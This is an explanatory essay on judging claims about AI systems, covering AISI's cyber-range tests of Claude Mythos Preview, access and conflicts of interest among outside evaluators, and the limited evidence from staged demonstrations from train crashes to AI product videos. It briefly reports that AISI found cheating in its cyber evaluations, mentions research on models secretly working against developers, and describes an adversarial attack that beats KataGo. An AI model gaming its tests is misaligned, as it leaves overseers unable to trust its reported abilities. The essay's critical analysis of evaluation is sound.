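The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed it in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation.

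AISI then received a version of Mythos Preview from later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten, so it matched the older version of Mythos Preview but succeeded half as often as the newer one. Epoch AI found that confusion between versions explained some of the public disagreement, because several early results came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

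Ten attempts are too few to be sure of either comparison. If two equally good versions made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their successes would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Stronger evidence for the newer version is that it also completed the second simulation, which no model had done before, and that it did well on other tests.

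AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks. Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt that used the full budget would cost at least $2,500 before discounts. A limit in dollars would give a different comparison, because the price of one token read by Mythos Preview would buy more than 200 from the cheapest model in AISLE's test. AISI's scores measure what each model can do with a given number of tokens, but a company with $2,500 to spend might do better with a cheaper model.

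AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its smaller tasks so that it can compare them over time, though it accepts that this understates what they can do. Mythos Preview still solved the six longest tasks every time, so that test could no longer measure its limit. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI said that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks but did not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

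The same procedure works for ordinary products. Suppose a vendor says its new assistant is "far better" than the old one at finding mistakes in contracts. A law firm could restate this as the share of 100 planted mistakes that each assistant finds. Suppose the old one finds 60 at $1 per contract and the new one finds 84 at $10. If the old assistant's misses are random, running it three times would find about 94 mistakes for $3 per contract, which beats the new assistant on both counts. If it misses the same 40 every time, extra runs find nothing new, and the new assistant may be worth its price. The firm would also have to count false alarms, which tend to multiply with repeated runs, and check that the version it tested is the one the vendor sells.

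### What testers can get access to

An independent tester may still depend on the developer for access, money or permission to publish, and the developer may also decide what the tester examines.

In June 2026, outside testers found that they could not fully test Claude Fable 5, the version of Claude Mythos 5 on public sale. Its filters screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused flagged test questions or the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead, depending on how testers reached the model. In Anthropic's coding product, only a separate log recorded the switch to Opus 4.8.

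Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers to questions Fable 5 refused and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but on the science test GPQA Diamond it lowered the score from 93.2% to 55.6% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Fable 5 must have refused at least 38% of the questions on that test. The higher score is useful to customers who would accept an answer from either model, and the lower one to customers who need Fable 5 itself. Neither score measures what Fable 5 could have done without the filters, and outsiders could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

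ARC Prize did not run its private puzzles on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize would not share the puzzles on those terms. It has since published scores for Fable 5.2, so the obstacle was evidently temporary.

Testers who work inside a company can see much more than outside testers. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the worst risks may arise during that use. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and no benchmark measures that. Apollo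 Research has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do this work itself, but the argument is sound for claims about how a company controls its models. It is less relevant to claims about what a product can do for customers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of AI-assisted programmers, was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace.

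OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These pilots are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

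Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible groups without being forced to, but agreed that it had not kept Altman's promise.

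### Money and the choice of tasks

OpenAI's funding of Epoch AI's FrontierMath is the best-known financial conflict of interest in AI testing. Epoch AI's low published score for o3 is good evidence that the funding did not stop it from publishing results that embarrass OpenAI, but weaker evidence about less visible decisions, such as which problems to include. OpenAI's access to some of the problems also gave it an advantage over its competitors, even if Epoch AI scored every model honestly.

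Testers who take no money from a developer can still have a stake in the result. AISLE sells software that works around AI models, so it benefits if customers believe that cheap models are good enough with the right software. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, and it found that models did better when conventional software first picked out suspicious code. Both companies explained their methods in enough detail for others to criticise them. A reader of AISLE's article found the problem with false alarms using only one of its models and the repaired code.

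Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, but personal ties are harder to rule out. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit, and that METR also has too few staff for the job. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the ties have affected any result.

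Even without paying outside testers, a developer can influence their results by choosing what they test. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws but described only a few in detail, and the replications used those few. Other models might do better on typical flaws than on these if Anthropic picked its most impressive examples, or worse if it picked ones that were easy to explain. A random sample from the full list would be much more informative, but Anthropic could not safely publish unrepaired flaws. At the launch it published cryptographic fingerprints of the details, which will let outsiders check later that the details have not changed, but not whether the flaws are typical.

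### Who controls publication

An assessor working inside a company sees trade secrets, so the company will want some say over what the assessor publishes. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information from its reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask its four assessors to delay publication.

These redactions can vary a lot, as two METR reports show. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from what the report itself points out, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,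 on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on missing evidence. Suppose half of all assessments find a serious problem, and developers remove half of those findings. Of 100 reports, 25 would describe a problem and 75 would look clean, including 25 that should not. If assessors can say that something important is missing, readers know which reports to doubt. Readers still cannot tell whether the missing part was bad news or a trade secret, and in METR's case much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so they have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

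Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. It complained about them less than three weeks after the pilot became public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to Apollo Research, and that the group might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If Apollo Research had been barred from discussing these limits, readers might have taken a vague final report as reassurance.

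### Deep access or distance?

The better kind of checker depends on the claim. For a product on public sale, a distant tester with an ordinary account is usually enough. Such a tester sees what customers see and can publish without anyone's permission, and others can repeat the tests. If several such testers agree, readers do not have to trust any one of them. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's arrangement, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

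An assessor's distance from the company is much less useful for checking claims about unreleased models or internal practices. METR could not have learned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research by testing through a public interface. A well-informed assessor whose evidence is partly secret is better than no assessor, if it can publish its conclusions and describe the limits on what it could see and disclose.

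Mythos Preview fell between these cases because Anthropic's claim was about what the model could do, but the model was unreleased. Checking the claim required both AISI, which had early access and published its own scores, and Epoch AI, which worked from public results and could criticise everyone's methods.

Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. OpenAI's assessors are in a similar position, since their pilots last only weeks or months and OpenAI decides whether to renew them. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if its staff are honest.

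A legal duty would weaken that incentive. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which start in 2028, should make it harder for a company to stop outside scrutiny altogether, but a company that can choose its auditor could still replace a strict one with a more lenient one.

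## What can a staged demonstration prove?

Most people are more likely to see a launch event, or a film of a weapon hitting its target, than to read an auditor's report or test an AI model themselves. In a staged demonstration, someone who wants the system to succeed arranges its performance for an audience. Even an honest demonstration can be weak evidence for what the organiser claims.

In 1988 the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished an experiment, whose outcome is open, from a demonstration or "display of virtuosity", whose outcome the organisers have arranged. A chemist who mixes two new compounds to see whether they react is doing an experiment, while a teacher who drops sodium into water in front of a class is giving a demonstration. The teacher has done it many times and would suspect a problem with the sodium before doubting the chemistry if nothing happened.

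Demonstrations are a good way to teach what experts already know, but problems arise when an audience mistakes one for an experiment. Collins's two main examples are crashes from 1984.

### The train and the fuel flask

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) sent spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks. It had made more than 7,000 such journeys since 1962 without an accident that released radioactivity, but some MPs, trade unionists and councillors worried that its case was not reaching the public. On 17 July 1984 the CEGB therefore drove a train into a flask at 100 mph on a test track at Old Dalby in Leicestershire. RAIL magazine gives the number of invited guests as 1,500. The Railway Magazine's eyewitness account, *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, describes music, marquees and a "carnival atmosphere".

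The flask weighed 48 tonnes and contained water and steel bars in place of fuel. It lay across the track on its wagon, with the joint between lid and body facing a 140-tonne locomotive and three carriages. The collision wrecked the locomotive and threw the flask about 55 metres. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) reports that the pressure inside fell from 0.69 to 0.688 megapascals, a change barely within the accuracy of the gauge. If the loss was real, about half a litre of water had escaped. Sir Walter Marshall, the CEGB's chairman, said to the television cameras that anyone who still doubted was "not going to be convinced by anything" (Collins and Pinch, 2002, *Crash!*).

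The CEGB openly described the event as "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise" in its brochure and data pack for guests, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984). Engineers had already run the collision on computers and with scale models, and in every model test the flask stayed intact and did not leak, so the result the audience had come to see was hardly in doubt. The engineers still learned something from the full-size crash, such as how far the flask would travel (their models had suggested about 130 metres).

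Critics had several objections to the set-up. The CEGB had removed the wagon's wheels, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. There were no rails beyond the point of impact, and a rail might have pierced the flask. The CEGB also used a newer type of flask, forged from a single block of steel so that it needed no welds. It was introducing this type to replace its original flasks, so the test flask's survival was weaker evidence about any older flasks still in use.

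Some of the CEGB's other choices made the test harder. It pressurised the flask to 100 pounds per square inch, when the pressure at the end of a typical journey was below three, and it aimed the train at the joint, where a leak was most likely. A derailed wagon may well have lost its wheels, too. An engineer could weigh all these points against each other, but a television viewer would not have known about them.

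A viewer also would not have guessed that the crash was the milder of two tests that year. In March the CEGB had dropped a flask of the same design nine metres onto a solid anvil, as international rules require. A flask dropped from that height lands at only about 30 mph, but Tso and colleagues give the peak force in the train crash as 29 meganewtons, about 40% of the 75 in the drop. The front of a locomotive crumples and spreads the force over a longer time, whereas the anvil barely gives way. The CEGB knew beforehand that the crash would be milder, because its early calculations had put the force from a high-speed train at about half that of the drop.

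The CEGB had a good case that a train would not break this flask, and the best evidence for it came from the less dramatic test. The crash did not show what a long fire, or a fall from a bridge onto rock, would do to the seals. Of 77 bridges that the CEGB's researchers visited along the flask routes, 55 were higher than nine metres, and the highest was 50 metres above the lowest ground.

Estimates of how often such accidents happen address this objection better than the crash does. The researchers expected a collision as severe as the staged one about once in 75,000 years, and the least likely event they studied, a flask falling more than 20 metres onto rock in a secondary impact, about once in 100 million years. Those figures could be wrong, but critics could examine the accident records behind them.

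### The burning airliner

On 1 December 1984, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 in the California desert, with 75 dummies as passengers. Quartz's *NASA made airliners safer by blowing one up in 1984* explains that people often survived the impact of an airliner crash but died in the fire. Fuel from torn tanks forms a fine mist that ignites easily. The airliner carried anti-misting kerosene, a jet fuel with an additive to prevent this. Engines need fuel that forms a mist, so a device on each one, called a degrader, broke down the additive just before the fuel burned.

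According to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), setting up impact conditions that the FAA considered survivable took more than four years. The aircraft was supposed to slide on its belly into steel posts that would cut open its wings. But a photograph on DVIDS, the US military's image service, shows the left wing digging into the ground while the aircraft was still sliding towards the posts. One post then went into an engine. The fireball took more than an hour to put out, and newspaper headlines called the fuel a failure.

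Specialists, however, generally considered the crash unrepresentative of the survivable crashes in which the fuel would help, according to *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration* (Hayduk, 1986). Hayduk, who worked at NASA, called the crash much more severe than planned and listed what had departed from the plan. Large quantities of degraded fuel, which had lost its protection, spilled out with hydraulic fluid. The ignition sources were hotter than expected, the right wing lost fuel in bulk, and the fuel had never been tested in the airflow patterns that formed over the wings and fuselage. The fire was also less severe than it looked. A lot of unburned fuel remained in and around the aircraft, and it had helped to cool the flames at first.

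The *Controlled Impact Demonstration Review* (1985), however, describes the impact as survivable because the cabin kept a habitable space and all the emergency exits worked. The two accounts are compatible, since a survivable impact can still release and ignite fuel in an unusual way. According to Encyclopedia.pub's *Controlled Impact Demonstration*, the FAA concluded that about a quarter of the passengers would have survived and that the fuel had not reduced the risk of fire enough.

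Nobody crashed a second Boeing 720 in the same way with ordinary kerosene, so it is hard to say how much the fuel helped. NASA and the FAA called the event a demonstration, but they did not control its outcome, so in Collins's terms it was closer to an experiment. A single run without a comparison is hard to interpret.

### Why viewers were surer than experts

Television viewers saw a flask survive and an airliner burn, and both films seemed to need no interpretation. Collins calls this "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he explains that scientific work looks "more decisively perfect—or wrong" to people further away from it.

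Part of the reason is that people at a distance get a shortened account. The film of the flask lasted a few seconds and left out the force measurements and the reason for removing the wheels. Specialists keep hearing each other's objections, so they are slow to become certain. The public and politicians also have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to let flask trains through a town, and small doubts are of little use to them.

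People watching a live event still depend on experts, even though they seem to be judging for themselves. Marshall said the public had been unwilling to take the experts' word and had wanted to see the test done, but viewers still had to take the experts' word that this flask was like the others and that the accident was severe enough. Marshall does not seem to have persuaded everyone who watched, and those who remained sceptical had reason to be, though few could have cited technical details such as the wheels and welds.

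### How much is one success worth?

An expert watching a demonstration should ask how likely the same result would have been if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the demonstration by this ratio gives its odds afterward.

Suppose a reliable system succeeds 95% of the time and a weak one 30%. If the maker announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, that result is about 3 times as likely with a reliable system as with a weak one (0.95/0.30). A viewer who had given the system a 20% chance of being reliable (odds of 1 to 4) should now put it at about 44%. If the maker announces five attempts in advance and all succeed, the ratio is (0.95/0.30)⁵, or about 318 to 1, and the same viewer should be almost 99% sure that the system is reliable.

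This changes if the maker can film several takes and show only the best, as in a best-of-*k* score. With ten independent takes, the maker of a weak system will get at least one successful take 97% of the time, and the maker of a reliable system almost always will.

| Takes allowed | Reliable system has a success to show | Weak system has a success to show | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
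| 2 | 99.8% | 51% | 2.0 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 66% | 1.5 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 |

A film that shows the best of ten takes is almost worthless as evidence. Even five such films give a combined ratio of only about 1.15. The same applies to an AI product video whose maker does not disclose the denominator, the total number of attempts. Even a suspicion of extra takes greatly weakens the evidence. If a viewer thinks it equally likely that the maker filmed one take or ten, the ratio falls from 3.2 to about 1.5.

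Showing every attempt is not enough if the attempts are too alike. The ratio of 318 to 1 holds only if each attempt is an independent test. But a weak system may succeed 30% of the time because it always works in 30% of situations and never in the others. If the maker picks one situation at random and repeats it five times, the ratio stays at about 3 to 1. If the maker knows which situations work and picks one of those, the weak system succeeds all five times, so the successes don't help distinguish it from a strong one.

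The train crash had this weakness. Marshall wanted viewers to conclude that flasks were safe in any accident they might realistically meet. The flask would have survived the crash if that was true, but it would also have survived if that was false because, for example, a long fire could ruin the seals. The likelihood ratio for this broad claim was therefore close to 1. The crash was strong evidence for the narrower claim that a flask of this design could withstand a locomotive at 100 mph, at least to anyone who had not seen the model tests.

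A likelihood ratio also depends on the alternative. Five announced successes are strong evidence against the hypothesis that a system succeeds 30% of the time. The ratio is only (0.95/0.90)⁵, or 1.3, if the alternative is a system that succeeds 90% of the time. A handful of successes can therefore rule out a bad system but can't distinguish an excellent one from a fairly good one.

### Intervals for small samples

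An interval gives the range of success rates that fit the result, so there is no need to pick a single alternative. The standard-error formula for benchmark scores works well for hundreds of questions but fails for a few trials. After five successes in five attempts, it gives an error of zero, as if the system could never fail.

An exact interval is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible result. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the success rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would happen only 2.5% of the time. A system with success rate *p* succeeds five times in a row with probability *p*⁵. Setting *p*⁵ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.48, so five out of five is compatible with any success rate from 48% to 100%.

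| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 28.4% to 99.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 47.8% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2% to 100% |

Exact intervals are slightly cautious, because with so few possible results their true coverage can't be exactly 95% and is usually higher, but they are still a fair guide to how little a short demonstration can establish. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a system that fails one time in six, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot. The intervals also assume that the audience sees every attempt and that the conditions resemble those of real use. If either assumption is wrong, the true uncertainty is larger.

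The CEGB recorded no releases in 7,000 journeys, so the exact interval for the chance of a release runs from zero to about 0.053% per journey. At 500 journeys a year, the upper end is one release about every four years. Hardly anyone thought the risk was that high, but the reasons for thinking it lower came from engineering and accident statistics. The journeys revealed little about severe accidents because the flasks had hardly been in any.

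### Possible or reliable?

A claim of possibility needs only one success. If a company says its robot can climb a ladder, one genuine climb proves it, no matter how often the robot fell off beforehand. A claim of reliability is about how often the robot succeeds, so the falls count too, and one climb provides very little evidence.

Organisers often prove that something can happen and let the audience infer that it always will. The CEGB's staged crash proved that a flask could survive a collision with a fast train. According to RAIL, the CEGB wanted to "finally prove" that flasks would never leak, even in a major high-speed crash. No number of crashes without a leak could prove that, although a single leak would have refuted it.

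For some purposes, knowing that a model can do a task is enough. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete its simulated network attack, the first success showed that it could. The other attempts were needed to estimate how often it would succeed. The owner of a similar network has reason to worry about even a low success rate, since an attacker can keep trying. But a company that wants to use the same model to check its own defences every night needs to know the rate.

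A staged demonstration can also show that a system is able to do a task without showing how much it costs. If each attempt costs $50 and the maker needed 1,000 attempts to film one success, that success cost $50,000, which perhaps no customer would pay.

A staged demonstration can prove a capability only if the success is genuine. In the late eighteenth century, audiences across Europe watched the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, defeat human opponents, but a chess player was hiding inside the cabinet. Specialists are not always good at spotting such tricks. When scientists investigated Jacques Benveniste's claim that water could retain a memory of substances no longer in it, they brought a stage magician.

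### Results that anyone can check

A few kinds of result keep their value however carefully someone stages them. They are hard to produce but easy to check. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no four fifth powers of positive whole numbers add up to another fifth power. L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin disproved this with a computer in 1966:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

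Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which anyone can check with a calculator. The computer had rejected an enormous number of other combinations first, and Lander and Parkin published only the one that worked. That selection makes no difference here, though it would be seriously misleading in a product video, because no search could have found four such numbers if Euler had been right. The probability of the result if the conjecture is true is zero, so the likelihood ratio against it is infinite. The same is true of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, that an AI model produced in 2026.

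If a company presents a counterexample as the work of its AI system, readers can check the mathematics in minutes, but they need records to check whether a person supplied the main idea. They also cannot tell from the counterexample how many other problems the system failed to solve.

The flask test looked like this kind of result, since anyone could see that the flask was in one piece and a gauge showed that it had held its pressure. Those checks were easy and sound. But Marshall's conclusion depended on the crash being representative of railway accidents, which was much harder to check.

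### When a demonstration fails

A failure in a staged demonstration is often more informative than a success, because the organisers tried to prevent failure. Suppose a maker chooses conditions so easy that a reliable system succeeds 99% of the time and a weak one 90%. A success is then weak evidence of reliability, because the reliable system is only 1.1 times as likely to succeed. A failure is much stronger evidence of a weak system, which is ten times as likely to fail (10% against 1%).

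A live demonstration can fail for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a loose cable or a pilot missing the runway. If a reliable system succeeds 95% of the time and a weak one 30%, a failure is 14 times as likely with the weak system, assuming nothing else can ruin the event. If there is a 20% chance that something unrelated ruins it, the reliable system will fail 24% of the time and the weak one 76%, so the ratio drops to about 3 to 1. If the chance is 50%, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1.

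The organisers and their critics will disagree about how likely such an accident was. Collins calls a related problem the experimenter's regress. A failed replication refutes the original finding only if the second scientist did the work properly. Much experimental skill is hard to put into words, so the two scientists can argue about that indefinitely. Similarly, a company whose robot falls over on stage can always blame the conditions, such as the floor, rather than the robot.

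Excuses for a failed demonstration are more credible if they refer to something the organisers specified beforehand. The defenders of anti-misting kerosene had a fairly strong case because NASA and the FAA had planned the impact in detail and the departures from the plan were visible on film, so nobody had to infer from the fire that the crash had gone wrong. But real crashes don't follow the planned conditions either. If the fuel protects passengers only when the wings tear open in the expected way and the engines spill little degraded fuel, it will save fewer lives than its supporters hoped, even if the test was unfair. The FAA's conclusion seems reasonable on that view, but one crash could not establish how narrow the fuel's useful range was.

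A failed demonstration is weaker evidence against a claim that a system can do a task than against a claim that it does so reliably. A system that succeeds one time in ten will fail five times in a row about 59% of the time. Its makers can fairly say that it can do the task, even though it is too unreliable to sell.

The same event can also fail to support one claim while supporting another. At impact, 97% of the Boeing's sensors on the structure, seats, dummies and cabin fittings were working. All but one row of seats stayed in place, and fire-blocking layers in the seats gave significant protection. These results attracted much less attention than the fireball, but they concerned equipment airlines could use without changing their fuel.

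## Which public AI demonstrations and contests were informative?

A public demonstration is most informative when someone other than the maker chooses the task, the audience would see any failure, and outsiders can check the result. Some of the best-known AI demonstrations met all three conditions, while others met none.

| Demonstration or contest | Who chose the task | Failures visible? | Could outsiders check the result? |
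|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's self-driving video (2016) | Tesla | No | No |
| Google's Gemini video (2023) | Google | No | Partly, from a blog post |
| Launch of the coding agent Devin (2024) | Its maker, Cognition | No | Partly, by redoing one job |
| DARPA's desert races for driverless vehicles (2004, 2005) | DARPA | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol (2016) | DeepMind, within the rules of Go | Yes | Yes |
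| First Proof's mathematics tests (June and October 2026) | Mathematicians | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts (October 2026) | OpenAI | Only as a total | Yes, though some need experts |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (July 2026) | The model's users | No | Yes, in minutes |
| Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzymes (September 2026) | Anthropic | Unclear | Only in part |

### Product videos and launches

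In 2016 Tesla released a promotional video of a Model X driving itself. Its caption said of the person behind the wheel, "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Boing Boing (2023) reported that the car was following a predetermined route and that human drivers had taken control at times. *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (Claims Journal, 2023) reported that the car seemed to stop at a red light and pull away at a green one, but that Tesla's system could not do either. Fortune (2023) reported that the car made mistakes and crashed into a fence on test runs along the same route.

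The public learned this more than six years later, and only because of a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in the case that the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system". But a film of one car on one route is poor evidence about a future product. The video also showed a best-of-*k* result, since Tesla left out the bad runs and did not disclose how many there were. Customers would have learned more about the car from the crash into the fence than from the successful run.

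In December 2023 Google released a video in which Gemini, its new AI model, seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about them in real time. The video's description disclosed that Google had sped up the responses. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google's staff had given the model still images and typed prompts, not voice or video. In one scene, Gemini appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the hand movements. According to Google's blog post about the video, staff had shown the model all three gestures together and typed a hint that it was a game.

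Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the Gemini video by saying "all the prompts and the model responses are real", Fortune (2023) reported. Even if that is true, whoever picked the frames and wrote the hint did part of the work that viewers credited to Gemini. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project, said the video showed what products built with the model "could look like". The Decoder (2023) noted that the model did have the underlying abilities. Google published its method in a blog post at the same time as the video, so journalists found the discrepancy within days, but most viewers probably never saw the post.

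The start-up Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that it could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". One launch video purported to show Devin earning money on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The software developer Carl Brown compared the video with the job the client had advertised and then did the job himself. According to ITPro, he needed 36 minutes, whereas Devin spent six hours and failed. Viewers could see Devin writing code, but few would have known what the client had asked for.

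Independent trials were not possible until Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024. The research lab Answer.AI then gave it 20 tasks. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes a $212 trial of ten tasks at another company, Liquid AI. Devin fully completed only the simplest task and partly completed another.

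These samples are small (the exact 95% interval for three successes in 20 is 3% to 38%), and both groups chose their own tasks. But they reported every attempt, which makes their results much more informative than the launch videos. Devin succeeded on Answer.AI's first two tasks but on only one of the other 18, so a team that had stopped after two would have been very impressed.

In the launch post, Cognition also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the software bugs it tried on the benchmark SWE-bench, when the previous record was about 2%. That was close to Answer.AI's 15%, although the tasks were different. The benchmark score would have given readers roughly the right expectations, unlike the videos.

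Devin has improved since then. Cognition reported in a later review that the share of Devin's code changes users accepted had doubled in a year. Some of that gain may be due to users learning which tasks to give it.

Viewers of robot demonstrations also have to ask whether a person is controlling the machine, as a hidden chess player controlled the Turk. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it and reported that a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset had controlled everything she saw it do. NEO took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. 1X was open about the remote control and planned to offer it to customers for chores that the robot could not yet do alone.

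A robot under full remote control would do just as well if its AI were useless, so the demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that NEO can work by itself. It was still decent evidence about the hardware, because it showed that NEO's hands could hold dishes and that the job was slow even with a human making the decisions.

### Contests with rules set in advance

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The course was 142 miles long and the prize was $1 million. Fifteen vehicles entered the final and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about seven miles. DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 over 132 miles, and five of the 23 finalists completed the course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize in just under seven hours.

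In the DARPA Grand Challenge, teams received the route coordinates only about two hours before the start, so they could not choose an easy route or repeat a bad run. DARPA also forbade remote control, and spectators could see where each vehicle broke down. The failures of 2004 made the successes of 2005 more informative. All but one of the finalists in the second race got further than the best vehicle in the first, so the improvement was not just one lucky run. But the courses were different, and easier terrain may explain part of the gain.

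Neither race tested driving among pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Stanley's victory was strong evidence that a car could drive itself along a marked desert route, but almost no evidence that it could cross a city. DARPA partly addressed this in 2007 with a race that included traffic.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind announced the match in advance and broadcast every game. AlphaGo won four and lost one.

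The score alone is weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player. If the two had been equally good, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. But many experts had expected Lee to win easily. Someone who gave AlphaGo a 10% chance in each game would have put the chance of this result at about one in 2,000. The match therefore refuted the sceptics, but it could not establish how much better than Lee the program was. A later version of AlphaGo provided much stronger evidence by winning 60 online games in a row against leading professionals.

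A Go program could win 60 games against professionals and still have a serious undiscovered weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that is stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not seem to detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who had studied the trick, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

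Professionals had not found this trick in ordinary play, because it requires moves that look terrible. Wang and colleagues needed a great many practice games against KataGo to discover it, whereas Lee played only five games against AlphaGo. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot test whether it had the same weakness. The fault has also been hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried several defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) and found new attacks that beat all of them.

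A Go match against a strong human is good evidence of how a program will do against other strong humans, but poor evidence of how it will do against someone who has studied its faults. Performance against that second kind of opponent matters more if the same kind of AI has to detect fraud or guard a computer network.

### Unpublished mathematics problems

Mathematicians began the First Proof project to find out whether AI systems can solve research problems without an expert's help. *First Proof* (2026) proposes using questions from mathematicians' own research that they had solved but not yet posted online, so the organisers know that an answer exists and a model cannot have memorised it.

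In February 2026 the project published ten such problems and gave the public a week to try them. It did not grade the answers or check how much people had helped the AI. OpenAI tried an unreleased model and initially thought six of its ten proofs were probably right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced that number to five after outside criticism.

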